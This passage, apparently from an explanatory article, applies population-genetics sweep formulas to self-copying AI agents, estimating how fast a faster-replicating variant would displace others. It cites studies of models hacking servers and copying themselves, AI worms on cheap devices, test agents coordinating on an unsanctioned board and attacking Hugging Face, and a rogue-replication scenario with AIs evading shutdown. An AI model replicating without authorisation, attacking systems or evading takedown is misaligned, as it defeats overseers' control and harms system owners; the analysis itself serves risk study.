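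The corrected formula requires Ns to be much larger than 1. Eriksson and colleagues compared their exact average with the logistic duration in populations of 1,000 and 10,000 organisms, each of which carries two copies of the gene. The two agree when ln(1/s) is small compared with the logarithm of the number of gene copies, and differ more as selection weakens. The corrected formula stays close to the exact result until Ns falls to about 2. Their exact formula gives the following averages, in generations, for N = 1,000.

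| s | Ns | Logistic formula | Corrected formula | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 28 | 27 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 138 | 104 | 103 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1,381 | 576 | 554 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 13,814 | 1,154 | 986 |

In the last row, the logistic formula's estimate is 14 times too long. A variant with no advantage that takes over by luck needs 999 generations on average, so an advantage of one in a thousand barely speeds up a successful takeover. It raises the chance of a takeover only from 0.1% to 0.16%. The outcome for such a variant depends almost entirely on drift, so its spread can hardly be called a sweep.

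Small populations have the same problem even when the advantage is large. Among 20 agents with s = 0.1, Ns is only 2. In the Moran model, the probability of taking over is 10.7% for a variant that copies itself 1.1 times as fast as the residents, 5% for one with no advantage, and 1.7% for one that is slower by the same factor. Hathcock and Strogatz show that when a disadvantaged variant does take over, the times follow the same distribution as for the favored variant. So a quick takeover in a group of 20 agents is weak evidence that the winning version copies itself better. Among 1,000 agents with the same s, the chance that the slower version takes over is negligible.

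### Does the correction still matter in a very large population?

The theorem of Boenkost and colleagues concerns the limit as N grows without bound, and the result depends on how s changes with N. If s stays fixed, the ratio of a successful sweep's duration to (2/s) ln N approaches 1, so the uncorrected formula is right in the limit. If s shrinks in proportion to N^(−b) for some b between 0 and 1, the right formula is (2/s) ln(sN), which is about 1 − b times the uncorrected one.

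A simulated population of 250,000 with s = N^(−0.2), or about 0.083, illustrates the second case. The uncorrected formula gives 299 generations, and (2/s) ln(sN) gives 239. Adding the term with Euler's constant, which disappears in the limit, raises the second figure to 253.

When s is fixed, the count of whichever version is rarer rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, then falls in another. When s shrinks as N grows, the plot also has a vertical section at each end. At the start, the variant's head start makes it appear to jump from one copy to about 1/s copies. At the end, the last residents disappear early, so their count appears to drop from about 1/s copies to none.

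A real population has one N and one s, so neither limit applies to it, and the correction has to be compared with the length of the whole sweep. At s = 0.1, the logistic formula gives a sweep time about 35 generations longer than the corrected formula at every population size. It therefore overestimates the time by 33% for 1,000 copies and 14% for a million. The overestimate would fall to 5% only at several quadrillion copies.

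## How long is a generation for a self-copying AI agent?

In a population of 1,000 with s = 0.1, a successful sweep takes about 104 generations. That is a little over four days if a generation lasts an hour, and four years if it lasts two weeks. Measurements and estimates of how long an agent needs to copy itself range from half an hour to about six days. This copying time determines how fast a sweep goes only while free machines remain. Once the machines are full, the speed depends on how long a copy keeps its machine, which could be far longer.

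While a population is expanding, the useful unit is the *copying cycle*, the time one agent takes to make another. Few copies lose their machines during expansion, so the time from a copy's start to its replacement is a poor measure of how fast the population changes.

### Copies that start together and copies that don't

The tally of 1,000 agents assumed that each generation replaced the previous one all at once. In such a synchronized population, the sweep takes 2 ln(N − 1)/ln(1 + s) generations, where 1 + s is the ratio of the faster variant's offspring per copy to the slower variant's.

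If copies start and stop at different times, some of the variant's new copies can make copies of their own before the generation ends. The gain compounds, like interest paid daily instead of yearly. The same value of s then acts as a difference in growth rates, and the sweep takes (2/s) ln(N − 1) generations. For 1,000 copies, ignoring drift, the two formulas compare as follows.

| Variant's copies for each resident copy | Generations if synchronized | Generations if overlapping | Extra time if synchronized |
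|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1,388 | 1,381 | 0.5% |
| 1.1 | 145 | 138 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 34 | 28 | 23% |
| 2 | 20 | 14 | 44% |
| 6 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 179% |

At an advantage of 10%, the difference is seven generations, much less than the 18 generations by which a single sweep typically differs from the average. The difference becomes serious only when the variant copies itself at least one and a half times as often as the resident.

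Agents' copying cycles will drift out of sync unless someone restarts the agents on a schedule. If each cycle takes a random time between 30 and 60 minutes, then after seven cycles the start times along a line of descent have a standard deviation of about 23 minutes, or half a cycle. Overlapping generations are therefore the better default assumption.

Uneven timing also affects how fast an expanding population grows. If every copy takes exactly 45 minutes to make another, the population doubles every 45 minutes. If copying times average 45 minutes but vary as widely as they do in the Moran model, it doubles every 31 minutes, because copies made early start making their own copies sooner. If copying times range only from 30 to 60 minutes, the effect is small, and the population doubles about every 44 minutes.

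### More copies or quicker copies

A variant can outgrow the resident by leaving more agents after each cycle or by finishing its cycles sooner. Suppose the resident doubles every cycle, with each agent making one working copy and both carrying on. A variant that leaves 2.2 agents per cycle instead of 2, or 10% more, grows faster by ln 2.2 − ln 2 = 0.095 per cycle. A variant that still doubles, but in a cycle 10% shorter, grows at ln 2/0.9 = 0.770 per resident cycle, compared with 0.693 for the resident. This advantage is 0.077, so the second variant would take about 24% longer than the first to take over.

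The advantage of a shorter cycle depends on how fast the population is growing. If each agent becomes R agents after one cycle, making the cycle 10% shorter gives an advantage of 0.111 × ln R. That is 0.122 in a population that triples every cycle, which is more than the advantage from the 10% increase in copies, and 0.011 in one that grows by 10% per cycle. In a population that has stopped growing, R is 1, and a shorter cycle gives no advantage if the agent also shuts down sooner. An agent that makes one copy and then shuts down only replaces itself, whether that takes nine hours or ten. A version that copies itself faster but keeps its machine just as long can still gain an advantage, because it can make more copies over its lifetime.

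If s is calculated from counts of both versions on two dates, it can be expressed per day, and the takeover formula then gives a time in days. Generation length matters when s comes from a model or an assumption, as it does in every AI example so far.

### Under an hour on a graphics server

The fastest measurements come from Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which puts each replication at 30 to 60 minutes. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, made a chain of three copies on rented servers in the United States, Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes per copy, and nobody intervened after the start.

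Most attempts in the study failed, though, which slows the population's growth. If a share q of attempts succeeds, and every attempt takes the same time τ whether it works or not, the population grows by a factor of 1 + q in each period τ and doubles in τ × ln 2/ln(1 + q). The table applies this formula to the study's success rates, with τ set to 45 minutes, the middle of the reported range. The last two columns are illustrations, since they assume that every copy keeps finding new machines and succeeds at the same rate.

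| Model and target | Success rate | Doubling time | Copies after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, first target | 81% | 53 minutes | 13,000 |
| GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B, first target | 33% | 1.8 hours | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, first target | 19% | 3 hours | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, second target | 9% | 6 hours | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third target | 6% | 9 hours | 3 |

The first row matches the best-known result from this work, which comes from a public simulator that Palisade built to chain copies together at the measured speeds and success rates. The Decoder reports that Opus produced 13,000 replicas in the simulator within twelve hours, or one doubling every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and the researchers call its result an upper limit.

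The upper limit of 13,000 copies after twelve hours assumes that every replica is as capable as Opus. In the experiments, Opus installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in 19% of its own attempts. If a single Opus agent kept making copies at its own rate and the Qwen copies continued at theirs, there would be about 65 copies after twelve hours.

The success rates also leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs at the first target and 327 of 421 at the third. If refusals count as failed attempts, its success rate at the first target falls from 19% to 7% and its doubling time rises from three hours to more than seven. Counting them this way probably overstates the delay, because a refusal may take much less time than an attempt.

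A larger omission is the time an agent needs to find a machine it can copy itself to. The researchers gave the agents weakly defended machines, each with enough graphics memory to run the model. Air and colleagues think that finding exploitable servers with suitable processors is likely to be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this search at scale. If the search took a day, the whole cycle would last about 25 hours, and halving the copying time would shorten it by only 2%.

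A version could also gain an edge by succeeding more often. If two versions copy at the same speed, one that succeeds in 33% of attempts gains on one that succeeds in 19% by ln(1.33/1.19), or 0.11 per cycle. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-122B had those success rates, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since they succeeded in 16 of 48 runs and 9 of 47. The two models have also never competed for the same machines.

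Doubling times are getting shorter as models improve. Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. If each attempt takes 45 minutes, that improvement cuts the doubling time from about nine hours to under one. Casanova-Mazet, quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, called this trajectory the part that is "genuinely new".

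### Days on a television box

Palisade's agents ran on processors that cost a dollar or more an hour to rent. In Anthropic's October 2026 study, Zhou and Freeman looked at much weaker hardware, where they expect a replicator to be slow, "with a doubling time of days". They ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with about 26 billion parameters, across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed the model writes fewer than 34,000 tokens a day, and an agent needs tokens for every step it plans and every command it issues.

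According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, Anthropic estimates that setting up a new host to run a model would take 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B-A4B and 28 to 51 hours for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Anthropic calculated these times from the measured speed and the number of tokens that setup required, and nobody has watched an agent complete a cycle on such devices. The estimates also leave out the time the agent would need to find the next device, get into it and move gigabytes of data. By comparison, a conventional worm can spread to tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes.

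Tom's Hardware calculated that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take about 6,300 "agent-years". That is the total work, which a growing population of agents would share. If each device, once set up, ran an agent that set up another device every 28 hours, reaching two million devices would take about 21 doublings, or 24 days. This is a minimum for that hardware, not a forecast, because it assumes perfect copying, no losses and a ready supply of victims.

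N should count agents instead of machines. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), peaked at more than two million devices. At 15 boxes per model, two million devices could host about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B. Using the device count as N would raise ln N from 11.8 to 14.5 and make the estimated sweep too long.

Anthropic's copying test, which ran on different machines, gives no better estimate of generation time. It used eight emulated Android devices that the researchers had left accessible without a login. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But the devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server. Instead, it set up Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundredth of its size, on the devices.

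In The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, says that nothing in Anthropic's experiments copied itself, broke into a machine or acted on its own initiative, and that the researchers arranged the test so that it would work. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and The Register's Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections, while Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw Anthropic's post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. Kurtzer is right that no model in the test copied itself, and the post says that the directing model ran elsewhere and that the open devices make the result an upper bound. His objection bears on whether small models can complete the cycle at all, but not on the estimate of how long it would take if they could, which depends on hardware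 speed.

### What happens when the machines are full

A population grows at its copying rate minus its loss rate. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, a network of compromised devices keeps growing only if those devices infect enough others. Losses hardly matter for an agent that copies itself in an hour, but they can determine whether the population grows if each copy takes days.

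Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, from a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. If every detection ended a copy and the risk stayed constant, the average copy would last 10/ln 2, or about 14 days. An agent that makes a copy every 150 hours would then gain 0.16 copies per day and lose 0.07, and its numbers would double in about eight days instead of four without losses. The ten-day figure is only a rough stand-in for how long a copy survives, because it describes intrusions into company networks that somebody eventually noticed, and the owner of a hijacked television box may never notice.

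Copying faster can also make a copy easier to find. According to TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic argues that an AI worm must trade stealth against speed because sending gigabytes to each new device leaves a noticeable trace on the network. In the example above, a variant that copied itself 10% more often would gain 0.016 per day, but it would lose that gain if the extra traffic raised its loss rate by about 23%.

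Growth stops when the free machines run out. A population that starts from one agent and doubles every cycle fills 1,000 machines in ten cycles, which takes less than nine hours at 53 minutes per cycle. In that time, a variant that makes 10% more copies per cycle than the resident raises its ratio to residents by a factor of 1.1^10, or 2.6. A whole sweep, from one copy in 1,000 to all but one, needs a factor of about a million, so nearly all of it would have to happen after the machines had filled up.

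Once every machine is occupied, a new copy can start only where an old one has stopped. If copies last two weeks on average, a fleet of 1,000 loses about 70 a day, and only those 70 machines can go to new copies, however quickly the agents could fill them. A generation therefore lasts two weeks, or about 340 hours, even if an agent can copy itself in one hour. The same 10% advantage then takes about 340 times as long to spread a variant through the fleet as it would with one-hour generations. Multiplying the number of generations in a sweep by the copying time would give an answer in days when the correct answer is in years.

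Slow detection therefore helps the population survive, which is why Air and colleagues worry that copies could appear faster than people can remove them. But it also slows turnover, so a faster-copying version takes longer to displace the others. If defenders removed copies at random within a day, and the agents refilled the machines just as quickly, the generation would shrink to a day and the faster-copying version would take over 14 times as fast.

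Dividing the number of copies by the number of replacements per day gives an estimate of the generation length in days. Only replacements that could bring in a different version count. If an operator restarts each agent every night from its own files on its own machine, no variant gains or loses copies, so the nightly restart is not a generation.

A variant's advantage per generation, s, may change when the generation length does. When machines are scarce, a variant that copies itself 10% faster keeps an s of about 0.1 only if each version wins vacant machines in proportion to how often it tries. Copying speed gives no advantage if the first agent to notice a vacancy always gets it, but if every agent races to fill the same vacancy, the faster version may win nearly every time. Traits that hardly mattered while the population was growing can also become decisive. A variant that keeps its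 machine 10% longer gains almost nothing while copies double every hour, but in a full population its advantage is 0.09 per generation.

The longer generation time also depends on agents not displacing one another. If a new copy can push an existing one off its machine, as the Moran model assumes, agents can take over machines as fast as they can displace the occupants, and the generation may again be close to the copying time. None of the tests at Palisade or Anthropic had two agents compete for the same machine.

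## How long would a takeover take in AI populations of different sizes?

A variant with s = 0.1 takes about 150 generations to displace the resident in a population of 10,000. That is eight days if a generation lasts 76 minutes and twelve years if it lasts 30 days. Nobody has measured s for a population of AI agents, so all such times are illustrative.

The table compares takeover times, in generations, from the simple formula, (2/s) ln N, and from the version that corrects for chance, (2/s)(ln(Ns) + 0.577). Some earlier figures use N − 1 in place of N, which changes the times by less than one generation.

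| N | s | Simple formula | Corrected for chance | Simple formula too long by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1,382 | 576 | 140% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 138 | 104 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 28 | 27 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,842 | 1,036 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 184 | 150 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 37 | 36 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 2,763 | 1,958 | 41% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 276 | 242 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 55 | 55 | 1% |

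The correction shortens the estimated takeover time by the same number of generations at every population size: 806 when s = 0.01, 35 when s = 0.1, and less than one when s = 0.5. Either formula is adequate when the copying advantage is large, but the simple one can be badly wrong when it is small.

The corrected times apply only to variants that take over. In the Moran model, a new variant takes over about once in 101 tries when s = 0.01, once in 11 when s = 0.1, and once in three when s = 0.5. The standard deviations of the successful takeover times are about 181, 18 and 4 generations, respectively.

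Tests of replication give a rough idea of which edges are plausible. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of its attempts, Opus 4.5 in 16% and Opus 4.6 in 81%. If every attempt took the same time and free machines never ran out, growth rates would differ by about 0.10 per attempt between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and by about 0.44 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Edges of 0.1 and 0.5 are therefore about the size of the gap between one release of a model and the next. An edge of 0.01 might come from a small improvement to an agent's instructions. None of these figures is a measured s. The first gap could easily be luck, since it rests on 2 successes in 36 runs against 6 in 37. The Opus models also installed another model's weights, so their offspring would not have inherited the skill.

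### How large could the population be?

In published experiments, AI agents that broke into machines and copied themselves have formed very small populations. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*) released a worm driven by a freely available language model into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. In 15 runs of seven days each, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, through chains about five copies long. In a group that small, luck affects the outcome more than an edge of 0.1 does.

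For this worm, N also depends on whether the inherited trait is a change to the agent or to the model. Only 5 of the 33 machines had the graphics processor needed to run the language model. Copies on the other machines ran the agent's code and sent their reasoning requests to a model elsewhere. (In the main experiments, the researchers served all these requests from a shared pool of processors.) For a change to the agent's code or instructions, N is the number of agent copies, while for a change to the model's weights, it is the number of model copies, which could have been at most five inside the network. Similarly, a million agents that share 10,000 copies of a model have N = 1,000,000 for a change to their instructions and N = 10,000 for a change to the weights. At s = 0.1, the corrected takeover times are 242 and 150 generations, respectively.

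A population of 1,000 is close in size to a real group of agents. In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent researchers to OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack.

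This was a swarm, not a self-copying population. OpenAI launched the agents in batches, and they found the board because they all installed software from the same internal store. No agent on the board descended from another, so there was no s to measure. Yet the incident could look like a sweep to someone who only counted the agents taking part. The first message on the board dates from the evening of July 8, and by the afternoon of July 11 the vast majority of the agents then active there were taking part in the attack. The behavior spread by communication, which can be much faster than descent, so (2/s) ln N does not apply.

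The published figure closest to 10,000 copies is the 13,000 that The Decoder reports from Palisade's simulator. A botnet of Kimwolf's size could host 133,000 copies, which is between the table's two larger sizes.

Populations of a million self-copying AI agents exist only in scenarios. Air and colleagues credit METR with introducing rogue replication, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct threat in 2024. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a later fictional scenario posted on LessWrong, branches off from the better-known forecast *AI 2027* and has about 100,000 rogue AIs running in November 2026 and about a million by spring 2027. A reply below the post puts the ceiling at a few million because the story's powerful Agent-2 model is too large to run in greater numbers. These figures are guesses, useful mainly as a sign that N = 1,000,000 is near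 the top of the range anyone has seriously described for the near future.

In the same scenario, Agent-2 leaks onto the dark web, and most of the existing rogue AIs are "quickly replaced by this more powerful variant". If "quickly" means a month, and Agent-2 started as one copy among a million, its log-odds would have had to rise by 13.8 to reach a majority, or 0.46 a day. The ratio of new to old would have doubled every day and a half. The whole population takes about five months to grow tenfold, which is one doubling every 45 days. A faster-copying variant could hardly gain that much on residents multiplying so slowly unless something was also removing them. The replacement is plausible because people in the story buy access to Agent-2 and launch it in many places at once, so it needs no edge in replication.

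### From generations to days and years

The table converts the time for a takeover with N = 10,000 and s = 0.1 into calendar time. The simple formula gives 184 generations, and the corrected formula gives 150.

| Generation length | What it stands for | Simple formula | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 minutes | agents displace one another as fast as Palisade's simulated copies spread | 10 days | 8 days |
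| 33 hours | the pace of the longest chains in the worm experiment by Guan and colleagues | 8 months | 7 months |
| 4 days | small models on cheap devices | 2 years | 1.6 years |
| 30 days | a full fleet in which a copy keeps its machine for a month | 15 years | 12 years |

The simulated population multiplied by e (about 2.72) every 76 minutes, which is 720 minutes divided by ln 13,000. The 33 hours are seven days divided by a chain of 5.1 successive copies. Slower chains in the same runs had fewer copies, so 33 hours may be too short for the average copy. Four days fits the "doubling time of days" that Zhou and Freeman expect on such devices. Digital Trends describes the same forecast as a doubling in roughly a day, and a one-day generation would cut the corrected time from 1.6 years to five months. The 30 days are an assumption that no measurement supports.

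Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the generation length, which varies by a factor of about 570 from the top row to the bottom and changes the takeover time in exact proportion. The edge, s, has the next largest effect. At N = 10,000, lowering s from 0.5 to 0.01 makes the corrected time 28 times as long, while raising N from 1,000 to 1,000,000 at s = 0.1 makes the time only 2.3 times as long.

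Population size N enters the formula only as a logarithm, so counting 5,000 agents when there are really 10,000 makes the estimated takeover time only 9% too short. Using the 33-hour copying time as the generation length, when copies actually keep their machines for 30 days, makes the estimate too short by a factor of 22. An investigator with limited time would do better to find out how often new agents replace those on existing machines than to improve the head count.

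With the most extreme values in the two tables, a takeover could last anywhere from 34 hours (N = 1,000, s = 0.5, 76-minute generations) to 161 years (N = 1,000,000, s = 0.01, 30-day generations). That range is too wide to be a useful forecast, but it would shrink quickly if someone counted both versions on two dates. If the faster version's log-odds rose by 0.025 a day, for example, its edge could be 0.1 with four-day generations or 0.75 with 30-day generations, and the simple formula would give two years for 10,000 copies in either case.

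### What if the population is still growing?

All of these figures are for a constant N, but a population of self-copying agents has to grow before it can fill its machines. At the simulator's pace, one agent becomes 10,000 in about 12 hours, while a sweep through 10,000 agents takes 10 days by the simple formula, or 20 times as long. The ratio is 2/s at every population size, because both times are proportional to ln N. A variant that appears during the expansion will therefore usually have completed only part of its sweep when the machines are full.

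Growth that both versions share leaves the log-odds line unchanged, because only the difference between their growth rates matters. But it can make the number of residents rise instead of fall. Suppose that 1 copy in 1,000 carries the variant, that residents grow at 0.02 per generation, and that variants grow at 0.12. The variant reaches half the population after 69 generations and 99.9% after 138, as it would in a constant population with s = 0.1. The 999 residents grow to about 4,000 at the halfway point and about 16,000 at the end, when there are some 16 million variants. In a constant population of 1,000, one resident would be left at the end. A variant can thus dominate a growing population while residents become more numerous, which matters to anyone trying to remove the resident version or recover a copy of it.

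When both versions are expanding, the advantage is often more naturally expressed as a *growth edge*, g, the fraction by which the variant's growth rate exceeds the resident's. If residents grow at rate r, variants grow at (1 + g)r, and the log-odds rise at rate gr. The earlier variant, which leaves 2.2 agents per cycle instead of 2, has a growth edge of 0.095/0.693, or about 0.14.

Suppose that a variant arises as a single copy when the population is n, so that its odds are 1 to n − 1. By the time the population reaches N, the residents have multiplied by some factor M. The variant, whose growth rate is always 1 + g times theirs, has multiplied by M^(1 + g), so the ratio of variants to residents has grown by a factor of M^g. While the variant is still a minority, M is close to N/n, and the odds when the population reaches N are

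about (N/n)^g / (n − 1).

The formula depends only on the population size when the variant arose, the final size and the variant's edge. The result is the same whether the expansion took 12 hours or 12 months, even if its speed varied along the way, as long as the variant's growth rate stayed ahead by the same fraction.

With N = 1,000,000 and g = 0.1, a variant that arises when there are 10 copies has odds of 100,000^0.1/9 = 0.35, or a share of 26%. A variant with the same edge that arises when there are 1,000 copies has odds of 1,000^0.1/999, or a share of 0.2%. The table gives the share at a million copies for several cases. It uses the exact value of M, because the approximation is too high once the variant makes up much of the population.

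| Population when the variant arises | No edge | g = 0.1 | g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 92% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.5% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% | 0.1% |

A variant that arises among the first 10 copies and grows no faster than the residents ends up with a larger share than one that arises among 1,000 copies and grows 50% faster. The early variant with g = 0.1 ends up with a 26% share, and a variant that arises at 1,000 copies would have to grow almost 90% faster than the residents to match it.

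Even the early variant would need an implausibly long expansion to become the majority. With g = 0.1 and a start among 10 copies, it reaches half the population only when there are more than 60 billion copies, and any real supply of machines would run out long before that.

### Luck during the expansion

A new variant is more likely to survive in a growing population than in a full one. In a full population, a lone variant with s = 0.1 has a 9% chance of lasting. In the earlier example of a growing population, where agents make a copy every 150 hours and last 14.4 days on average, a new line has about a 57% chance of lasting even with no advantage. Copying 10% more often raises this to about 61%. So many variants survive during growth, and faster copying improves their chances only slightly.

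Chance also makes the final shares vary widely. Suppose no copies are lost, each agent copies itself at random moments, and a variant with g = 0.1 arises among 10 copies. When the population reaches a million, a tenth of such variants have less than 4% of the copies, half have less than 20%, and a tenth have more than 47%. The shares vary this much because the variant's first few copies may come early or late, which shifts the timing of all its later growth. The same randomness affects the nine residents, but it partly averages out among them. Even with no copying advantage, a tenth of variants would end with more than 23%, which is above the median for variants with the advantage. A large share after an expansion is therefore weak evidence that a version copies itself better, since it may just have been among the first.

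The derivation assumes that each version grows in proportion to its own numbers, but the worm of Guan and colleagues did not clearly grow this way. The number of machines it had reached rose in a roughly straight line at first and then leveled off as the easy targets ran out, whereas a population in which every copy makes more copies should accelerate. The agents reserved targets so that no two attacked the same machine, and all shared one pool of processors. Either of these might have kept additional copies from adding much speed. If a shared bottleneck limits growth, an agent that works faster may gain nothing from its speed. Even with the full benefit of its edge, a variant with g = 0.1 that arose as the fifth copy would have held 22% of the worm's 20 machines at the end, compared with 20% for a variant with no edge, a difference too small for any experiment of that size to detect.

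Once the machines are full, the variant may lose its advantage, for instance if it was only quicker to find free machines. Its share then stays roughly where the expansion left it, apart from drift. If it keeps an advantage of s = 0.1 per generation, its share keeps growing from there. In a population of a million, a variant that arose among 10 copies needs about 10 more generations to reach a majority, and one that arose among 1,000 needs 62. With 30-day generations, that is about ten months for the early variant and five years for the late one. At the simulator's copying speed, the population grows from 10 copies to 1,000 in under six hours, so a delay of a few hours in when the variant arises can postpone its majority by about four years.

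## What if the edge is not constant, or copies compete only locally?

A variant's edge may last for only part of its sweep, for example if it comes from a security hole that device owners gradually patch or a trick that stops working once defenders recognize it. To take over a population of 1,000, a variant must raise its log-odds by 13.8, and in each generation they rise by the edge at that time. The variant therefore takes over only if these increases add up to 13.8 before the edge disappears. The takeover times so far also assume that any copy can replace any other. If agents compete only with others nearby, takeover is slower even with a constant edge.

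### An edge that rises and falls

Suppose that a variant's edge over the resident alternates between +0.3 per generation for ten generations and −0.1 for the next ten. Each cycle of 20 generations adds 3 to the log-odds and takes away 1, the same net gain as a constant edge of 0.1. On the smooth curve, the variant takes over a population of 1,000 copies in 126 generations if it starts in a good spell and 139 if it starts in a bad one, compared with 138 for the constant edge. *Fitness in time-dependent environments includes a geometric contribution* (2011) reports that, in a large class of models, the time average of the difference in growth rates determines the course of the sweep.

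When a variant's edge changes between generations, its average growth rate relative to the resident determines whether it gains ground. The growth rate here is the logarithm of the number of copies the variant leaves for each copy the resident leaves. Averaging the copy numbers themselves can give the wrong answer. A variant that leaves 50% more copies than the resident in one generation and 40% fewer in the next leaves 5% more on average, yet it shrinks by 10% relative to the resident over the two generations, since 1.5 × 0.6 is 0.9.

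Averaging the edge over calendar time can also mislead. Suppose that in quiet months a copy keeps its machine for ten days and the variant has an edge of +0.3 per generation, while in months with many takedowns a copy lasts one day and the edge is −0.1. The two edges average +0.1. But the three generations in a quiet month add 0.9 to the variant's log-odds, and the 30 generations in a month of takedowns subtract 3, so the variant loses ground over the two months.

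The average says little about a variant's first few generations, when one bad spell can wipe it out. Uecker and Hermisson (2011), in *On the Fixation Process of a Beneficial Mutation in a Variable Environment*, provide a method for calculating the odds when the edge and the population size change in any way over time. In the Moran model with a constant population, a lone variant survives with probability

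1 / (1 + ∫ e^(−S(t)) dt),

where S(t) is the total edge it has accumulated by generation t and the integral runs over all future time. A constant edge of 0.1 gives the familiar 9.1%. With the alternating edge, the probability is 17.7% for a variant that arises at the start of a good spell and 3.2% for one that arises at the start of a bad spell. Averaged over all starting times it is 8.9%, so the alternation mostly changes which variants survive. *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* finds a stronger version of this effect in populations where many mutations compete at once: the mutants that arise near the start of a favorable spell dominate the average chance of takeover.

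Real conditions rarely alternate on a schedule. *Fixation and absorption in a fluctuating environment* (Danino, 2017) gives formulas for the chance and average time of a takeover when the edge fluctuates at random around an average. Both depend on the size of the fluctuations and how long each one lasts. The log-odds line can be used to estimate how much the duration matters. If each generation's edge is equally likely to be +0.3 or −0.1, the sweep of 1,000 copies still takes about 138 generations on the average path, but the fluctuations alone give it a standard deviation of about 24. If each value lasts ten generations, the standard deviation is about 74. Drift contributes only 18, so an unsteady environment can easily be the larger source of uncertainty.

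### An edge that fades

If the edge starts at 0.1 and fades by about 1% per generation, then s = 0.1e^(−0.01t), and the edge halves every 69 generations. Over any length of time, it adds at most 0.1/0.01 = 10 to the variant's log-odds. A lone copy among 10,000 starts at −9.2, so the smooth curve levels off at about 0.8, a share of 69%.

| N | Share at which the smooth curve stalls | Typical share for a variant that survives its early days |
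|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 16% |

The last column is higher because surviving variants get ahead of the smooth curve, as they do when the edge is constant. Only about 8% of new variants survive, and those that do grow as if they had started from about 12 copies on average. Population size matters far more with this fading edge than with a constant one, because it determines whether the variant takes over almost completely or remains a small minority.

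A variant whose edge starts at 0.1 can finish the sweep of 10,000 copies on the smooth curve only if the edge takes at least 128 generations to halve. In general, the edge's half-life must be at least 69% of the time the sweep would take if the edge stayed at its starting value. If copies keep their machines for a month and defenders patch the hole a variant exploits within a few months, the variant will probably never come close to taking over.

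Once the edge is gone, only drift changes the shares. A variant that has stalled at 69% of 10,000 copies has a 69% chance of eventually replacing the resident. But in the Moran model it takes about 6,200 generations on average for one of the two versions to disappear, so for practical purposes they coexist.

### An edge that shrinks as the variant spreads

The edge can also depend on how common the variant is. A version that launches many copies may attract few takedowns while rare, then many more once defenders learn to look for it. If the edge falls from 0.1 to 0.05 as the variant goes from rare to universal, the first half of the sweep hardly changes, but the second half takes about twice as long. A sweep through 1,000 copies then takes about 200 generations on the smooth curve instead of 138.

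If the edge falls to zero before the variant is universal, the sweep stops. For example, an edge of 0.1 − 0.2p, where p is the variant's share, is 0.1 when the variant is rare, zero at 50%, and negative above that. In a population of 1,000, the variant takes 101 generations to reach 45%, compared with 67 for a constant edge, and then slowly approaches 50%. If chance raises its share to 60%, takedowns bring it back down, and if its share falls to 40%, its edge becomes positive again.

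An infinite population would stay at 50% forever. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) explains that a finite population typically fluctuates around this balance point until chance eliminates one of the versions. With 1,000 copies and the edge above, the standard deviation of the variant's share is about seven percentage points, so chance would be very unlikely to eliminate either version within a few hundred generations.

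The wait for one version to die out grows exponentially with population size. *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* finds the same for competing strategies that can coexist. In this example the wait grows roughly as e^(0.025N), a factor of about 12 for a population of 100 and about 70 billion for 1,000. A group of 100 agents would therefore lose one version fairly soon, while a group of 1,000 would keep both for as long as the takedowns continue in the same way.

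Someone who measured s while the variant was rare would find 0.1 in all of these cases and could wrongly predict a takeover. They could discover the error only from counts taken after the variant had spread.

### An edge that needs a second copy

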